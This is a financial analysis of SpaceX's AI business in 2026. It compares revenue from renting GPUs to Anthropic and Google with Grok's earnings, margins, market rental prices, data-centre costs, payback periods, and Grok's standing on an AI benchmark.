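Anthropic has made much firmer commitments to other suppliers. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. On the estimate above, its firm commitment to SpaceX is about 7 percent of that amount. Anthropic pays a higher price for short-term compute, partly in exchange for the right to stop buying it.

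## How much does SpaceX earn from renting compared with Grok?

In the third quarter of 2026, SpaceX earned about $5.0 billion by renting compute to a single customer, almost certainly Anthropic. SpaceX does not publish Grok's revenue, but it can't have been more than about $2.0 billion and was probably less than half that. Renting therefore brings in several times as much revenue as Grok. The profit from renting is harder to work out, because SpaceX reports the rentals, Grok, X and Cursor as one segment.

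### The AI segment before and after the rentals

The operating margin in this table is operating income divided by revenue.

| AI segment | 2025, full year | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.2 billion | $2.56 billion | $7.56 billion |
| Operating income | −$6.36 billion | −$1.26 billion | $0.43 billion |
| Operating margin | about −200% | −49% | 6% |
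| Adjusted EBITDA | −$1.2 billion | $1.15 billion | $4.95 billion |

The figures are SpaceX's own. Benzinga took the 2025 adjusted EBITDA from the company's investor fact sheet, and the third-quarter results appear in 金融界's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the October results and call.

In 2025 the segment's operating loss was about twice its revenue. The loss had been only $1.6 billion the year before. In its *S-1/A*, an amended version of its listing document, SpaceX attributed the increase mainly to cloud computing, facilities and staff. So xAI was apparently paying other companies for compute in the same year it left more than half of Colossus idle.

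In the same document, SpaceX told investors to expect several years of investment before the segment's adjusted EBITDA was reliably positive. Adjusted EBITDA turned positive in the second quarter, when Anthropic started paying, and more than quadrupled in the third. SpaceX had evidently only recently begun planning on rental income of this size.

SpaceX reported a second-quarter loss of $1,257 million, down from $1,524 million in the same quarter of 2025. The Verge incorrectly gave the loss as $1.5 billion, slightly less than a year earlier, and seems to have used the 2025 figure.

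### Separating the rent from everything else

SpaceX divides the segment's revenue into only two lines, advertising on X and "AI solutions and infrastructure". The second line combines rentals with Grok subscriptions, sales of Grok to businesses, X subscriptions and, since August, Cursor. The Primer Desk (2026), an analysis of SpaceX's filings, describes Grok's share as modest and undisclosed.

The second quarter is the easiest to separate, because SpaceX said how much its new cloud services agreements had added:

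solutions and infrastructure − new cloud agreements = $2,194 million − $1,600 million ≈ $600 million

That $600 million includes X subscriptions, so Grok must have earned less than that in the quarter. The rentals brought in at least 2.7 times as much as Grok, even though Anthropic was paying a reduced fee and had been a customer only since May.

The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* errs in the other direction by attributing the quarter's AI revenue almost entirely to renting out GPUs. Rentals made up 62 percent of the segment's revenue but about 92 percent of its growth since the first quarter, which may explain the claim.

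For the third quarter, SpaceX's accounts give no total for the rentals, but subtracting Customer B's payments from the solutions and infrastructure line gives the following split:

| AI segment revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Billions of dollars | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Customer B, almost certainly Anthropic | 5.03 | Calculated from its share of company revenue |
| Google, any other tenants, Cursor, Grok and X subscriptions | 1.99 | Remainder |
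| Advertising on X | 0.54 | Reported by SpaceX |
| Total | 7.56 | Reported by SpaceX |

The split within the middle row can only be estimated. Google was still paying a reduced fee, and neither company has disclosed the amount. The Cursor purchase took effect on August 14, according to *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value* (Nordqvist, 2026). SpaceX therefore counted Cursor's revenue for 48 of the quarter's 92 days.

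Solutions and infrastructure revenue was $475 million in the first quarter, before the rentals began. Excluding rentals, it grew by about 25 percent to $600 million in the second. If this non-rental revenue grew another 25 percent in the third quarter, Grok and X subscriptions would together bring in about $740 million, leaving $1.25 billion from Google, Cursor and anyone else.

Grok may have grown faster than that. SpaceX told investors in August that usage by customers who pay for Grok by volume had tripled after the July release of Grok 4.5. EconoTimes reports that the company also named wider adoption of Grok as one cause of the segment's third-quarter growth. But even if revenue from Grok and X subscriptions had doubled in three months to $1.2 billion, Anthropic alone would have paid more than four times as much.

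Grok's revenue is small mainly because few of its users pay. About 117 million people a month used Grok's AI features in March 2026, up from 89 million in December, according to SpaceX's listing document. If all $475 million of first-quarter solutions and infrastructure revenue had come from Grok, it would have earned about $1.35 per user per month, and the true figure is lower. Each new user at that level of revenue brings in little money and needs some compute.

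### Do rentals bring in more than half of SpaceX's revenue?

Rentals brought in less than half of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, contrary to the claim that they bring in more than half. The AI segment supplied 52 percent, but that included advertising, Grok and Cursor. The solutions and infrastructure line, which includes rentals, supplied 48 percent, so rentals supplied at most 48 percent.

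Rent's share is realistically 35 to 44 percent. The lower figure counts only Customer B. The upper figure assumes that Grok and X subscriptions earned no less than in the second quarter and that everything else in the line was rent. That leaves nothing for Cursor, so the true share is somewhat below 44 percent.

Rentals did bring in more than half of the AI segment's revenue, between 67 and 85 percent on the same assumptions. The claim probably comes from confusing the segment with the company, or from mistaking the segment's 52 percent share for the rentals' share.

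### A 6 percent margin and a 45 percent margin

SpaceX's other large business is Connectivity, which is mostly Starlink. It is much more profitable than the AI segment on one measure and about equally profitable on another:

| Third quarter of 2026 | AI segment | Connectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $7.56 billion | $5.25 billion |
| Operating income | $0.43 billion | $2.37 billion |
| Operating margin | 6% | 45% |
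| Adjusted EBITDA | $4.95 billion | $3.50 billion |
| Adjusted EBITDA margin | 66% | 67% |

The AI segment looks as profitable as Starlink on adjusted EBITDA because that measure leaves out depreciation. Suppose a company buys a GPU for $40,000, expects it to last five years and rents it out for $10,000 a year. Electricity and staff cost $1,500 a year. The chip's annual adjusted EBITDA is $8,500, a margin of 85 percent. After $8,000 of annual depreciation, operating income is $500, a margin of 5 percent.

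Satellites wear out too, but they cost Connectivity much less relative to its revenue. In the second quarter, depreciation and amortization came to 19 cents per dollar of Connectivity's revenue and 74 cents per dollar of the AI segment's. The company-wide figures have the same problem. *SpaceX's stock soars as Elon Musk reveals crushing earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reported third-quarter adjusted EBITDA of $8.8 billion and operating income of $2.8 billion. The AI segment accounts for three quarters of the difference.

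SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, told investors in August that the new rental deals had generated "high incremental EBITDA margins". He was right, but that means little. Between the first and second quarters, the segment's revenue rose by $1,743 million and its adjusted EBITDA by $1,755 million, so the costs counted in this measure fell by $12 million even as revenue grew.

Connectivity's 45 percent margin is also somewhat inflated. SpaceX launches its own Starlink satellites and, as The Primer Desk points out, charges Connectivity only what the launches cost. An operator that bought launches on the market would also pay for the launch company's profit, which would lower its margin. This is unlikely to explain much of the 39-percentage-point gap, since all depreciation comes to only about a fifth of Connectivity's revenue.

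### Why the rental margin is hidden

The AI segment's 6 percent margin is not SpaceX's margin on rentals, because the segment's costs also include developing Grok. In the second quarter, the segment spent $2,178 million on research and development, equal to 57 percent of its costs and 85 percent of its revenue. Connectivity spent 7 percent of its revenue on research and development. Without this spending, the AI segment would have had an operating profit of $921 million instead of a loss.

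That would be a margin of 36 percent, but it isn't the rental margin either, because it includes the revenue and costs of X and Grok. SpaceX may also have counted under research some chips it was about to hand over to a tenant. Between the first and second quarters, research spending fell by $201 million, even though SpaceX was adding chips, while the direct cost of earning revenue rose by $650 million. Most likely, SpaceX moved the depreciation of the Colossus chips from research to direct costs when Anthropic took them over.

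Changes from quarter to quarter give another rough indication:

| AI segment | First to second quarter | Second to third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Added revenue | $1.74 billion | $5.00 billion |
| Improvement in operating income | $1.21 billion | $1.69 billion |
| Share of added revenue kept | 70% | 34% |

SpaceX kept so much of the added revenue in the second quarter because it was renting out chips it already owned and was paying for either way. By the third quarter, it was depreciating many new chips and had taken on Cursor's staff and costs. The 34 percent is closer to what a growing rental business might earn, but it is an unreliable guide because it also reflects Cursor and spending on Grok.

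The segment's third-quarter profit limits the possibilities somewhat:

loss on everything else = profit on rentals − $0.43 billion

If SpaceX earned a 30 percent margin on Customer B's $5.0 billion, it made $1.5 billion from that customer and the rest of the segment lost $1.1 billion. At 50 percent, the rest lost $2.1 billion. Both margins are plausible. At 58 percent, the rest would have lost about $2.5 billion, as much as the whole segment lost in the first quarter, when it had no rentals and bore the cost of all the chips itself. A much higher margin would imply a large rise in the cost of Grok, X or Cursor, which is possible, but the accounts don't show one.

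The rentals are very likely profitable and offsetting a loss elsewhere in the segment. Grok probably accounts for most of that loss, since it is the part that needs expensive training. But SpaceX hasn't published the costs of each business, so the sizes of the profit and the loss are unknown.

### Can SpaceX reach $100 billion a year by December?

Johnsen forecast in August that SpaceX would reach $100 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, counting all three segments and Cursor. Cloud services were to contribute the most. He based the figure on expected revenue for December alone:

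annualized revenue = December revenue × 12

SpaceX would therefore need revenue of about $8.3 billion in December, not $100 billion over the year. Its revenue was $27.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so even if it earned $8.3 billion in each of the last three, the total for the year would be about $52 billion.

Third-quarter revenue averaged $4.86 billion a month, or $58 billion annualized, so December revenue has to be about 71 percent higher. Much of the increase is already under contract. The estimate below uses the full monthly fees from Anthropic and Google. It assumes that Connectivity keeps growing at its third-quarter rate of 22 percent a quarter, or about 30 percent from mid-August to mid-December, and that everything else stays the same.

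| Billions of dollars a month | Third-quarter average | December estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.68 | 3.10 |
| Google, any other tenants, Cursor, Grok and X subscriptions | 0.66 | 1.58 |
| Advertising on X | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Connectivity | 1.75 | 2.28 |
| Rockets and launches | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Total | 4.86 | 7.73 |
| Annualized | 58 | 93 |

The estimate is about $7 billion below the forecast, or $0.6 billion in December. It slightly overstates the added revenue from Google because it includes the full fee without subtracting whatever Google was already paying in the third quarter. But it also assumes no growth in Grok or advertising and counts Cursor for only about half of the period. A full month of Cursor revenue and some growth in Grok could plausibly close part of the gap.

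The $6.7 billion contract from July matters more. It is probably with Anthropic, in which case the estimate already includes it. If SpaceX signed it with another customer, the extra $1.1 billion a month would raise annualized revenue to about $106 billion, well above the forecast.

SpaceX also has to deliver Anthropic's remaining chips on time, since a delay of a few weeks could push part of the higher fee into January. Musk said in October that SpaceX expected to install about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in each remaining month of the year, and the company repeated its $100 billion forecast on the same call. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its third-quarter report, lists expected annualized revenue among the predictions that investors should not rely on too heavily. That is standard legal language, but it is more cautious than Musk, who said in August that SpaceX would reach its forecast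 "if we basically did nothing".

The forecast is achievable but far from certain. The claim about half of revenue was wrong in the third quarter, but if the forecast is met, it may be right by the end of the year, since Anthropic and Google supply 52 percent of December's total in the estimate above.

In October, according to 金融界, Musk forecast annualized revenue of between $500 billion and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Even the lower figure is more than ten times what the contracts with Anthropic and Google are worth at their full rates, about $48 billion a year. Musk linked the forecast to Grok Bot rather than to rentals alone. SpaceX wants to sell this assistant to companies as a kind of virtual employee, and Musk said it might eventually use most of SpaceX's compute. He described it as the fastest-growing product he had ever seen. In the third quarter, though, Grok, Cursor, X subscriptions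 and Google's rent together brought in about $8 billion on an annualized basis.

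## Does a chip earn more rented out or running Grok?

Most of SpaceX's GPUs earn more rented out, because Grok doesn't have enough paying customers to keep them busy. Google pays about $11.46 an hour for each one. If Grok brought in $1 billion a year, that would average about 52 cents an hour for each GPU at Colossus. But the GPUs that Grok does keep busy may earn nearly as much as Anthropic first agreed to pay. Training could be worth more than either, although it brings in no money at the time.

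### The choice for one hour of one GPU

The owner of a GPU can rent it to someone else, use it to serve its own model's customers, or use it to train its next model. It should rent if:

rent − running costs > serving value, and
rent − running costs > training value

All of these are amounts per GPU-hour, which is the use of one GPU for one hour.

- **Rent** is what a tenant pays.
- **Running costs** are electricity, cooling, repairs and staff. The price of the GPU is not among them, because the owner has already paid it and can't get it back by turning the tenant away.
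- **Serving value** is the extra revenue the owner's model earns because it has this GPU, minus running costs.
- **Training value** is the extra profit that an hour of training can be expected to bring later, minus running costs. The owner has to reduce it for the chance that the training fails and for the wait.

Serving value depends on demand for the model. A GPU adds revenue only if paying customers are waiting for it, so the first GPUs an owner assigns to its model usually earn the most and the last ones may earn nothing. Suppose a company has 1,000 GPUs and could use them for its chatbot like this:

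| GPUs | Use | Revenue per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Business customers | $12 |
| Next 150 | Subscribers | $6 |
| Next 250 | Free users who see advertising | $1 |
| Last 500 | None, for lack of users | $0 |

A tenant offers $5 per GPU-hour, and running costs are the same either way. Leaving training aside, the company should keep the first 250 GPUs and rent out the other 750, which brings in $5,850 an hour. Renting out everything would bring in $5,000, and keeping everything would bring in $2,350.

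The chatbot's average revenue is $2.35 per GPU-hour, less than half the rent. A manager going by that average would rent out all 1,000 GPUs and earn $850 an hour less than by keeping 250 for the chatbot. If the chatbot had twice as many business customers and subscribers, the company should keep 500 GPUs at the same rent.

### What Google pays and what Grok earns

Google's price per GPU-hour follows from the contract:

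$920 million ÷ 110,000 GPUs ≈ $8,364 per GPU per month

$8,364 ÷ 730 hours ≈ $11.46 per GPU-hour

If Google is paying $800 million a month, as the New York Times reported, and received proportionally fewer GPUs, the hourly price per GPU is unchanged. If it received all 110,000, the price is about $9.96.

Grok's revenue is harder to pin down. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, cites an estimate by Antoine Chkaiban, an analyst at New Street Research, that Grok was earning less than $1 billion a year in May. Taking the full $1 billion and the roughly 220,000 GPUs at Colossus:

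$1 billion ÷ (220,000 GPUs × 8,760 hours) ≈ $0.52 per GPU-hour

Google's price is 22 times as high, but the comparison is rough because Google probably has newer and faster GPUs than most of those at Colossus. Anthropic's original contract is a better match because it covered Colossus itself, along with part of Colossus II. Its price of $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs works out to $5.27 per GPU-hour, ten times the figure for Grok.

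Grok has also grown since May. Estimated third-quarter revenue of about $740 million from Grok and X subscriptions would come to $1.54 per GPU-hour over the same 220,000 GPUs, still well below either rent.

The number of GPUs is the weakest part of the calculation, because Grok never used all of Colossus. Advisor Perspectives' *Forget Grok. Musk's AI Edge Is Infrastructure, Not Software* puts Grok's use at 11 percent of the site's computing power. If that means 11 percent of the GPUs, Grok ran on about 24,000, and each earned up to $4.72 an hour, close to what Anthropic agreed to pay. The New York Times reported only that xAI used less than half of Colossus in 2025. If it had used half, the figure would be $1.04 an hour. The two reports are compatible if the 11 percent excludes training.

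So SpaceX was in much the same position as the company in the example. A small number of its GPUs may have earned a decent amount from Grok, and most earned nothing. Renting out the idle ones cost it almost no Grok revenue. To match Google's price, Grok would have to earn its $1 billion on fewer than 10,000 GPUs.

The GPUs at Colossus were also of limited use for training. SpaceX ran into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centers, according to a Bloomberg report covered in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Both problems slow training because faster chips have to wait for slower ones and all of them have to wait for the network. Inference is affected much less because a small group of chips can run a complete copy of the model by itself. A tenant that mainly needed to answer its users' questions could therefore get more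 use out of Colossus than SpaceX could.

Renting out Colossus was an easy decision under the rule because both serving value and training value were low for most of the site. Colossus II is a harder case because SpaceX trains Grok there and the site's GPUs are newer.

### How the price compares with market rents

In 2023, when Nvidia's H100 was new and scarce, some suppliers charged as much as $8 an hour to rent one. By the end of 2024, rents of $2 to $3 were common. An investor could reasonably have expected them to keep falling as chips aged and factories caught up with demand. Chkaiban's first estimate of the Anthropic deal, $3 billion to $4 billion a year for Colossus, implied a rent of only $1.56 to $2.08 per GPU-hour.

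Renting a B200, a newer Nvidia GPU, on the spot market cost 28 percent more in November 2026 than in May, according to Silicon Data figures in 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. Prices rose 22 percent for 12-month contracts and 14 percent for 24-month contracts. Tenants were paying a growing premium for immediate use, which usually means they expect a shortage to ease. Nebius, a neocloud, raised its on-demand prices for four Nvidia GPUs by between 17 and 21 percent on October 1, according to Scott (2026) in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*.

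The H100 market prices below come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), a news report reposted on a Chinese investors' forum, gives an index that the company Ornn compiles from actual transactions. The later B200 and B300 figures come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

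| GPU or contract | Price per GPU-hour | Date |
|---|---|---|
| H100, transactions | $2.74 | Mid-October 2026 |
| H100, advertised | $3.53 | Mid-October 2026 |
| H200 | $6.53 | November 23, 2026 |
| B200 | $9.07 to $9.52 | Late November 2026 |
| B300 | $10.85 to $10.87 | Late November 2026 |
| Anthropic's original contract | $5.27 | Full rate from July 2026 |
| Google's contract | $11.46 | Full rate from October 2026 |

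Google is paying about 5 percent more than the late-November market price of a B300. It is hard to judge that price without knowing exactly which GPUs Google has, but the B300 is probably the right comparison, because SpaceX was mostly installing GB300s in the autumn, which combine B300s with Nvidia's own general-purpose processors. The Ornn index for a B300 peaked at around $14.30 in mid-October, when the price in Google's June contract was about 20 percent below the market.

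The H200 rents for more than twice as much as the H100, which looks like too large a gap. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, which makes it better at inference but probably not worth twice the rent. The two prices come from different indexes, which may cover different kinds of contract, and the H100 price is a month older. The difference between roughly $3 for the oldest chips in the table and $11 for the newest is probably real, but differences of a dollar or so between sources are too small to rely on.

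SpaceX's asking prices support the $11.46 figure. The chip research company SemiAnalysis reported that SpaceX had cut its rent for small clusters of B200-generation GPUs from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, roughly what it charges Anthropic and Google for large blocks. Small customers had been paying extra because they had trouble finding chips anywhere. Rents had still been rising a few weeks earlier, when SemiAnalysis last updated its figures.

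SemiAnalysis found that contract prices for renting the B300 and GB300 fell 10 percent in November, the first monthly decline on record for most contracts, according to 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). Musk replied that clusters of up to about 5,000 GPUs were getting cheaper, but large clusters with fast connections were still getting more expensive. He said SpaceX's average rent was rising, as EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) also reports.

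Musk may well be right, since many small clusters can't replace a large connected one. But he is talking about the price of something his own company rents out, and the public indexes don't separate large clusters from small ones.

### Why were GPUs scarce?

Demand grew faster than companies could make chips, and Musk told investors in August that memory was the main limit. According to SpaceX's transcript, he said memory production was growing about 20 percent a year while demand was growing 200 percent, "maybe higher". Three companies make nearly all of the fast memory that GPUs need.

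Growth of 200 percent means demand triples. If supply and demand were equal at the start, after one year supply would be 1.2 times its original level and demand 3 times, so producers could meet only two fifths of demand. After two years they could meet about a sixth. In practice the gap can't grow that wide, because prices rise until some buyers give up or use less.

Musk's figures are probably too pessimistic about AI chips. Memory makers can move production from phones and laptops to AI, so memory for GPUs can grow faster than memory as a whole. Newer chips can also do more work with the same amount of memory. SpaceX more than tripled its capacity in the year to June, which would have been impossible if every buyer were limited to 20 percent growth. His basic point is sounder than his figures, because memory factories take years to build and AI companies can double their orders in months.

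Long contracts made the shortage worse for anyone who needed chips quickly. For most of 2026, large AI developers and hyperscalers, which could borrow more easily than smaller companies, took almost all new GPUs on contracts of up to five years, according to 华尔街见闻's account of the SemiAnalysis findings. Few were left for rentals of less than three years. With so few short-term deals, a few desperate tenants could push the price up sharply, so short-term rents overstated how scarce GPUs were overall.

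SpaceX benefited from this, because almost nobody else was offering large blocks of running GPUs on short terms.

Cheaper AI may also have increased demand. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in November that the cost of producing a token, the small unit of text a model reads or writes, had fallen by nearly 60 percent since May and that this had encouraged more use. She also said customers were renewing multi-year contracts for H100-generation GPUs at twice the original price. Both statements come from DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026), a machine-written summary of Nvidia's results call, so the exact figures need some caution, though their direction agrees with market prices.

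### What does a gigawatt cost?

High rents show that SpaceX should rent out GPUs it already owns and doesn't need. Whether it should buy more depends on what they cost. Published estimates range from less than $3 billion to more than $30 billion per gigawatt, mostly because some leave out the chips.

Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* has the lowest figure. The research company PitchBook found in an earlier draft of SpaceX's listing document that the first two clusters at Colossus II cost $2.7 million per megawatt, or $2.7 billion per gigawatt. Morningstar compares this with Anthropic's $1.25 billion a month and concludes that SpaceX would earn back its spending in less than a month. Its figures are slightly inconsistent, because it also says payback would take 2.2 months if the cost were double, which implies 1.1 months at the stated cost.

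The $2.7 million almost certainly excludes the GPUs, although Morningstar doesn't say whether it does. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that SpaceX's GPUs draw between 1.4 and 2.0 kilowatts each with their supporting electronics, so a megawatt can power 500 to about 700 of them. If that $2.7 million per megawatt included the GPUs, each would have cost at most $5,400, including its share of the building and the power supply. Nvidia's current GPUs cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Morningstar also calls the figure roughly a quarter of the industry benchmark, which puts the benchmark at around $11 million per megawatt, a normal price for a building with power and cooling but no computers.

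Cape Fear Advisors calculated a range for the full cost from SpaceX's own spending. For the upper end, it divided the AI segment's total capital expenditure so far by the capacity SpaceX had at the end of September:

$58.8 billion ÷ 1.7 gigawatts ≈ $34.5 billion per gigawatt

This is too high as a measure of finished capacity because it includes sites still under construction. The lower end, $22.5 billion, comes from SpaceX's plans for the fourth quarter and combines the smallest planned spending with the largest planned increase in capacity. It is probably too low because SpaceX also gets equipment through leases and other financing that don't count as capital expenditure ($3.9 billion in the first half of the year), and its unpaid bills rose by $5.0 billion in the third quarter.

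| Estimate | Cost per gigawatt | Are the chips included? |
|---|---|---|
| First Colossus II clusters, draft listing document | $2.7 billion | Almost certainly not |
| SpaceX, lower estimate | $22.5 billion | Yes |
| Nscale, equipment only | $28.1 billion | Yes, but not the building |
| CoreWeave | $30 billion | Yes, judging by the amount |
| SpaceX, upper estimate | $34.5 billion | Yes, with some unfinished sites |
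| Nscale, one complete site | about $37 billion | Yes |

Figures for two neoclouds, CoreWeave and Nscale, also from Cape Fear Advisors, suggest that a complete gigawatt costs around $30 billion. SpaceX may build for less because it works quickly and makes some of its own power equipment, but the chips are the largest cost, and it buys them from Nvidia like everyone else.

Spending in a single quarter is a poor guide to the cost of a gigawatt. SpaceX spent $15.8 billion on AI compute in the second quarter and added 0.4 gigawatts, or about $40 billion per gigawatt, but some of the money paid for equipment that it would only switch on later.

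### Can SpaceX earn its money back in a year?

Johnsen, the finance chief, told investors in August that new spending on compute was paying for itself in less than a year. He said it was almost like an ordinary cost of making sales, because the money came back so quickly. The payback period is:

payback period = cost per gigawatt ÷ (yearly rent per gigawatt − yearly running costs per gigawatt)

The table below assumes that each GPU draws 2 kilowatts, so a gigawatt powers 500,000 of them. It also assumes running costs of 50 cents per GPU-hour, or $2.2 billion a year per gigawatt, which should cover electricity with a good deal left for repairs and staff. Utilization is the share of hours that a tenant pays for.

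| Rent per GPU-hour | Utilization | Payback at $22.5 billion | Payback at $34.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $11.46 | 100% | 6 months | 9 months |
| $11.46 | 70% | 8 months | 13 months |
| $5.00 | 100% | 14 months | 21 months |
| $5.00 | 70% | 21 months | 32 months |
| $2.74 | 100% | 28 months | 42 months |

Johnsen's claim is plausible at the prices SpaceX was charging in late 2026. A fully rented gigawatt pays for itself within a year if tenants pay at least $5.64 per GPU-hour at the lower cost, or $8.38 at the higher cost. SpaceX's large customers were paying between $10 and $12. If the GPUs draw less than 2 kilowatts each, a gigawatt powers more of them and pays for itself sooner.

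The claim covers only new GPUs that SpaceX rents out. The numbers work only if the year is counted from when the rent begins, although SpaceX pays for some equipment months earlier. A year is also longer than its customers have promised to stay. Google's six guaranteed months at the full rate come to about $50,000 per GPU. On the assumptions above, a GPU and its share of the site cost between $45,000 and $69,000, so Google's guaranteed payments would cover between about 70 percent and all of that, before running costs. After that, SpaceX depends on Google staying or on finding another tenant at a similar price.

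On the same call, Musk said that a watt of computing power using Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of GPUs, might bring in $30 to $50, presumably per year, but stressed that this was "just a guess". That would be $30 billion to $50 billion a year per gigawatt. If a gigawatt of Rubin GPUs costs no more than a gigawatt of the current generation, it would pay for itself in about 6 to 15 months.

Existing contracts already reach that range:

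| | Yearly revenue per watt |
|---|---|
| SpaceX's fleet in October 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors | about $15 |
| Anthropic's original contract | $23 to $33 |
| Musk's guess for Rubin | $30 to $50 |
| Google's contract | $50 to $72 |

The contract figures are the yearly fee divided by the number of GPUs and by 1.4 to 2.0 kilowatts per GPU. So Musk's guess is not especially high for a GPU rented at late-2026 prices, but it would be very high as an average for all of SpaceX's compute, which was bringing in about $15 per watt in October. That average includes GPUs that train Grok, serve users who don't pay, or have only just started running. At $15 per watt, revenue would take 18 to 28 months to match the cost of the fleet.

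A GPU's lifespan determines how much its owner makes after the payback period, and how low the rent can go before the purchase loses money. It doesn't affect the payback period itself unless the GPU stops earning before then. If a GPU lasts five years and a tenant pays for every hour, buying and running it costs between $1.53 and $2.08 per GPU-hour, excluding interest. If it lasts three years, the cost is between $2.21 and $3.13. Google is paying several times that, and Anthropic's original $5.27 is also well above it. The $2.74 that an H100 earns, however, would not cover the $3.13 at the top of the three-year range.

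Falling rents are a bigger risk than worn-out chips. Suppose a gigawatt of GPUs earns $5 per GPU-hour in its first year and half as much in each year after that:

| Year | Rent per GPU-hour | Rent minus running costs | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.00 | $19.7 billion | $19.7 billion |
| 2 | $2.50 | $8.8 billion | $28.5 billion |
| 3 | $1.25 | $3.3 billion | $31.8 billion |
| 4 | $0.63 | $0.5 billion | $32.3 billion |

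In the fifth year the rent would no longer cover running costs, and the owner would switch off the GPUs. A gigawatt that cost $22.5 billion would pay for itself early in the second year, but one that cost $34.5 billion never would, no matter how long the chips lasted.

Rents for older GPUs held up much better than this in 2026. Musk argued in August that old chips could become more useful, since smaller models keep getting better and an H100 might one day run one as capable as a human engineer. SpaceX is pricing its older chips less optimistically. It is offering about 50,000 H200s that Anthropic decided not to renew for around $5 an hour each in early 2027. That is 23 percent below the market price in late November, but still above the full cost of a new GPU.

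### What is an hour of training worth?

Rents and subscriptions are easy to count, but training value is a guess about the future. Suppose a company needs 1 million GPU-hours for a training run that would bring in extra profit worth $25 million today if it succeeds. With running costs of 50 cents, the training value is:

(chance of success × $25 million) ÷ 1 million GPU-hours − $0.50

If a tenant offers $5 per GPU-hour, the company would keep $4.50 after running costs. Training is worth more than that if its chance of success is above 20 percent. It is worth $5.75 per GPU-hour at a 25 percent chance and $3.25 at 15 percent. Nobody can estimate a new model's chance of success to within a few percentage points, so two sensible managers could easily disagree about whether to train or rent.

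Musk's measure, revenue per GPU, assigns no value to training, so it makes renting look better than it is. The rent is also certain for at least a few months, while the benefits of training may never come. An owner under pressure to show quarterly results will tend to rent out more chips than it should.

SpaceX has not gone that far. Musk told investors that perhaps 10 percent of its compute would go to training Grok, with the share falling over time and most of the rest used for inference or rented to others. Ten percent of its capacity at the end of September would be 0.17 gigawatts, or between 85,000 and 121,000 GPUs. At Google's price of $11.46 per GPU-hour, SpaceX could rent those out for $8.5 billion to $12 billion a year. That is at least eight times what Chkaiban thought Grok was earning in May, so training on that scale makes sense only if SpaceX expects Grok to become a much larger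 business. SpaceX might not find customers for all of the GPUs at that price, in which case the rent it gives up by keeping them would be somewhat lower.

SpaceX's behavior in the rental market supports the same conclusion. In late November, Musk said that SpaceX urgently wanted to rent GB300s from other companies to run Grok, so that it could use
 for training all the GPUs at Colossus II that it hadn't rented out. According to 华尔街见闻, he would only consider GPUs already switched on, and asked for good software support and physical security.

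SpaceX was looking for GPUs to rent while renting out its own, which is consistent with the rule. Inference can run on small clusters, which were getting cheaper, while training needs the large connected ones. If SpaceX pays around $11 an hour for an outside GPU to free one of its own, it must think an hour of training on a Colossus II GPU is worth at least that much. The search also means Grok had enough users by then to need more GPUs than SpaceX was willing to take from training, though those users weren't necessarily paying enough to cover the rent.

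The rule also works poorly when an owner applies it one hour at a time. Half a training run doesn't produce half a good model, and customers who can choose between models have little reason to pay the same price for one that is only nearly as good. The last hours of a run can be worth far more than the rent, even if the first hours would be worth nothing on their own. An owner therefore has to compare the value of the whole run with the rent that all its GPUs would earn over those months. The 90-day exit clause makes it easier for SpaceX to postpone that choice, but a model that is already behind may fall further behind in the meantime.

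## Why did Grok fall behind, and is SpaceX still trying to catch up?

Grok led a well-known AI ranking in July 2025 but was well behind by spring 2026. It nearly caught up in August, then was far behind again by November. Software problems and the months spent fixing them probably explain more of this than a shortage of chips, since xAI left more than half of its first large data center idle in 2025. SpaceX is still trying to catch up, but it has dropped several side projects, and Grok 5, the model it is relying on, is at least eight months late.

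### How far behind is Grok?

Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests AI models independently of their developers, combines nine tests into a single score, the Intelligence Index. Version 5, released on October 27, gives equal weight to office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. One coding test measures whether the people who maintain a piece of software would accept the model's change to it. The questions or answers are private for 60 percent of the index, which makes it harder for developers to train their models to the test.

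Grok 4.7, the newest version SpaceX has fully released, scores 35, according to *SpaceXAI*, Artificial Analysis' comparison of the company's models. The leaders' scores below are from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), as of mid-November, after OpenAI released GPT-6.2. The scores for Kimi and Claude Haiku are from late October.

| Model | Developer | Intelligence Index, version 5 |
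|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | highest |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | about 62 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 59 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | 36 |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 35 |
| Grok 4.6 | SpaceX | 31 |

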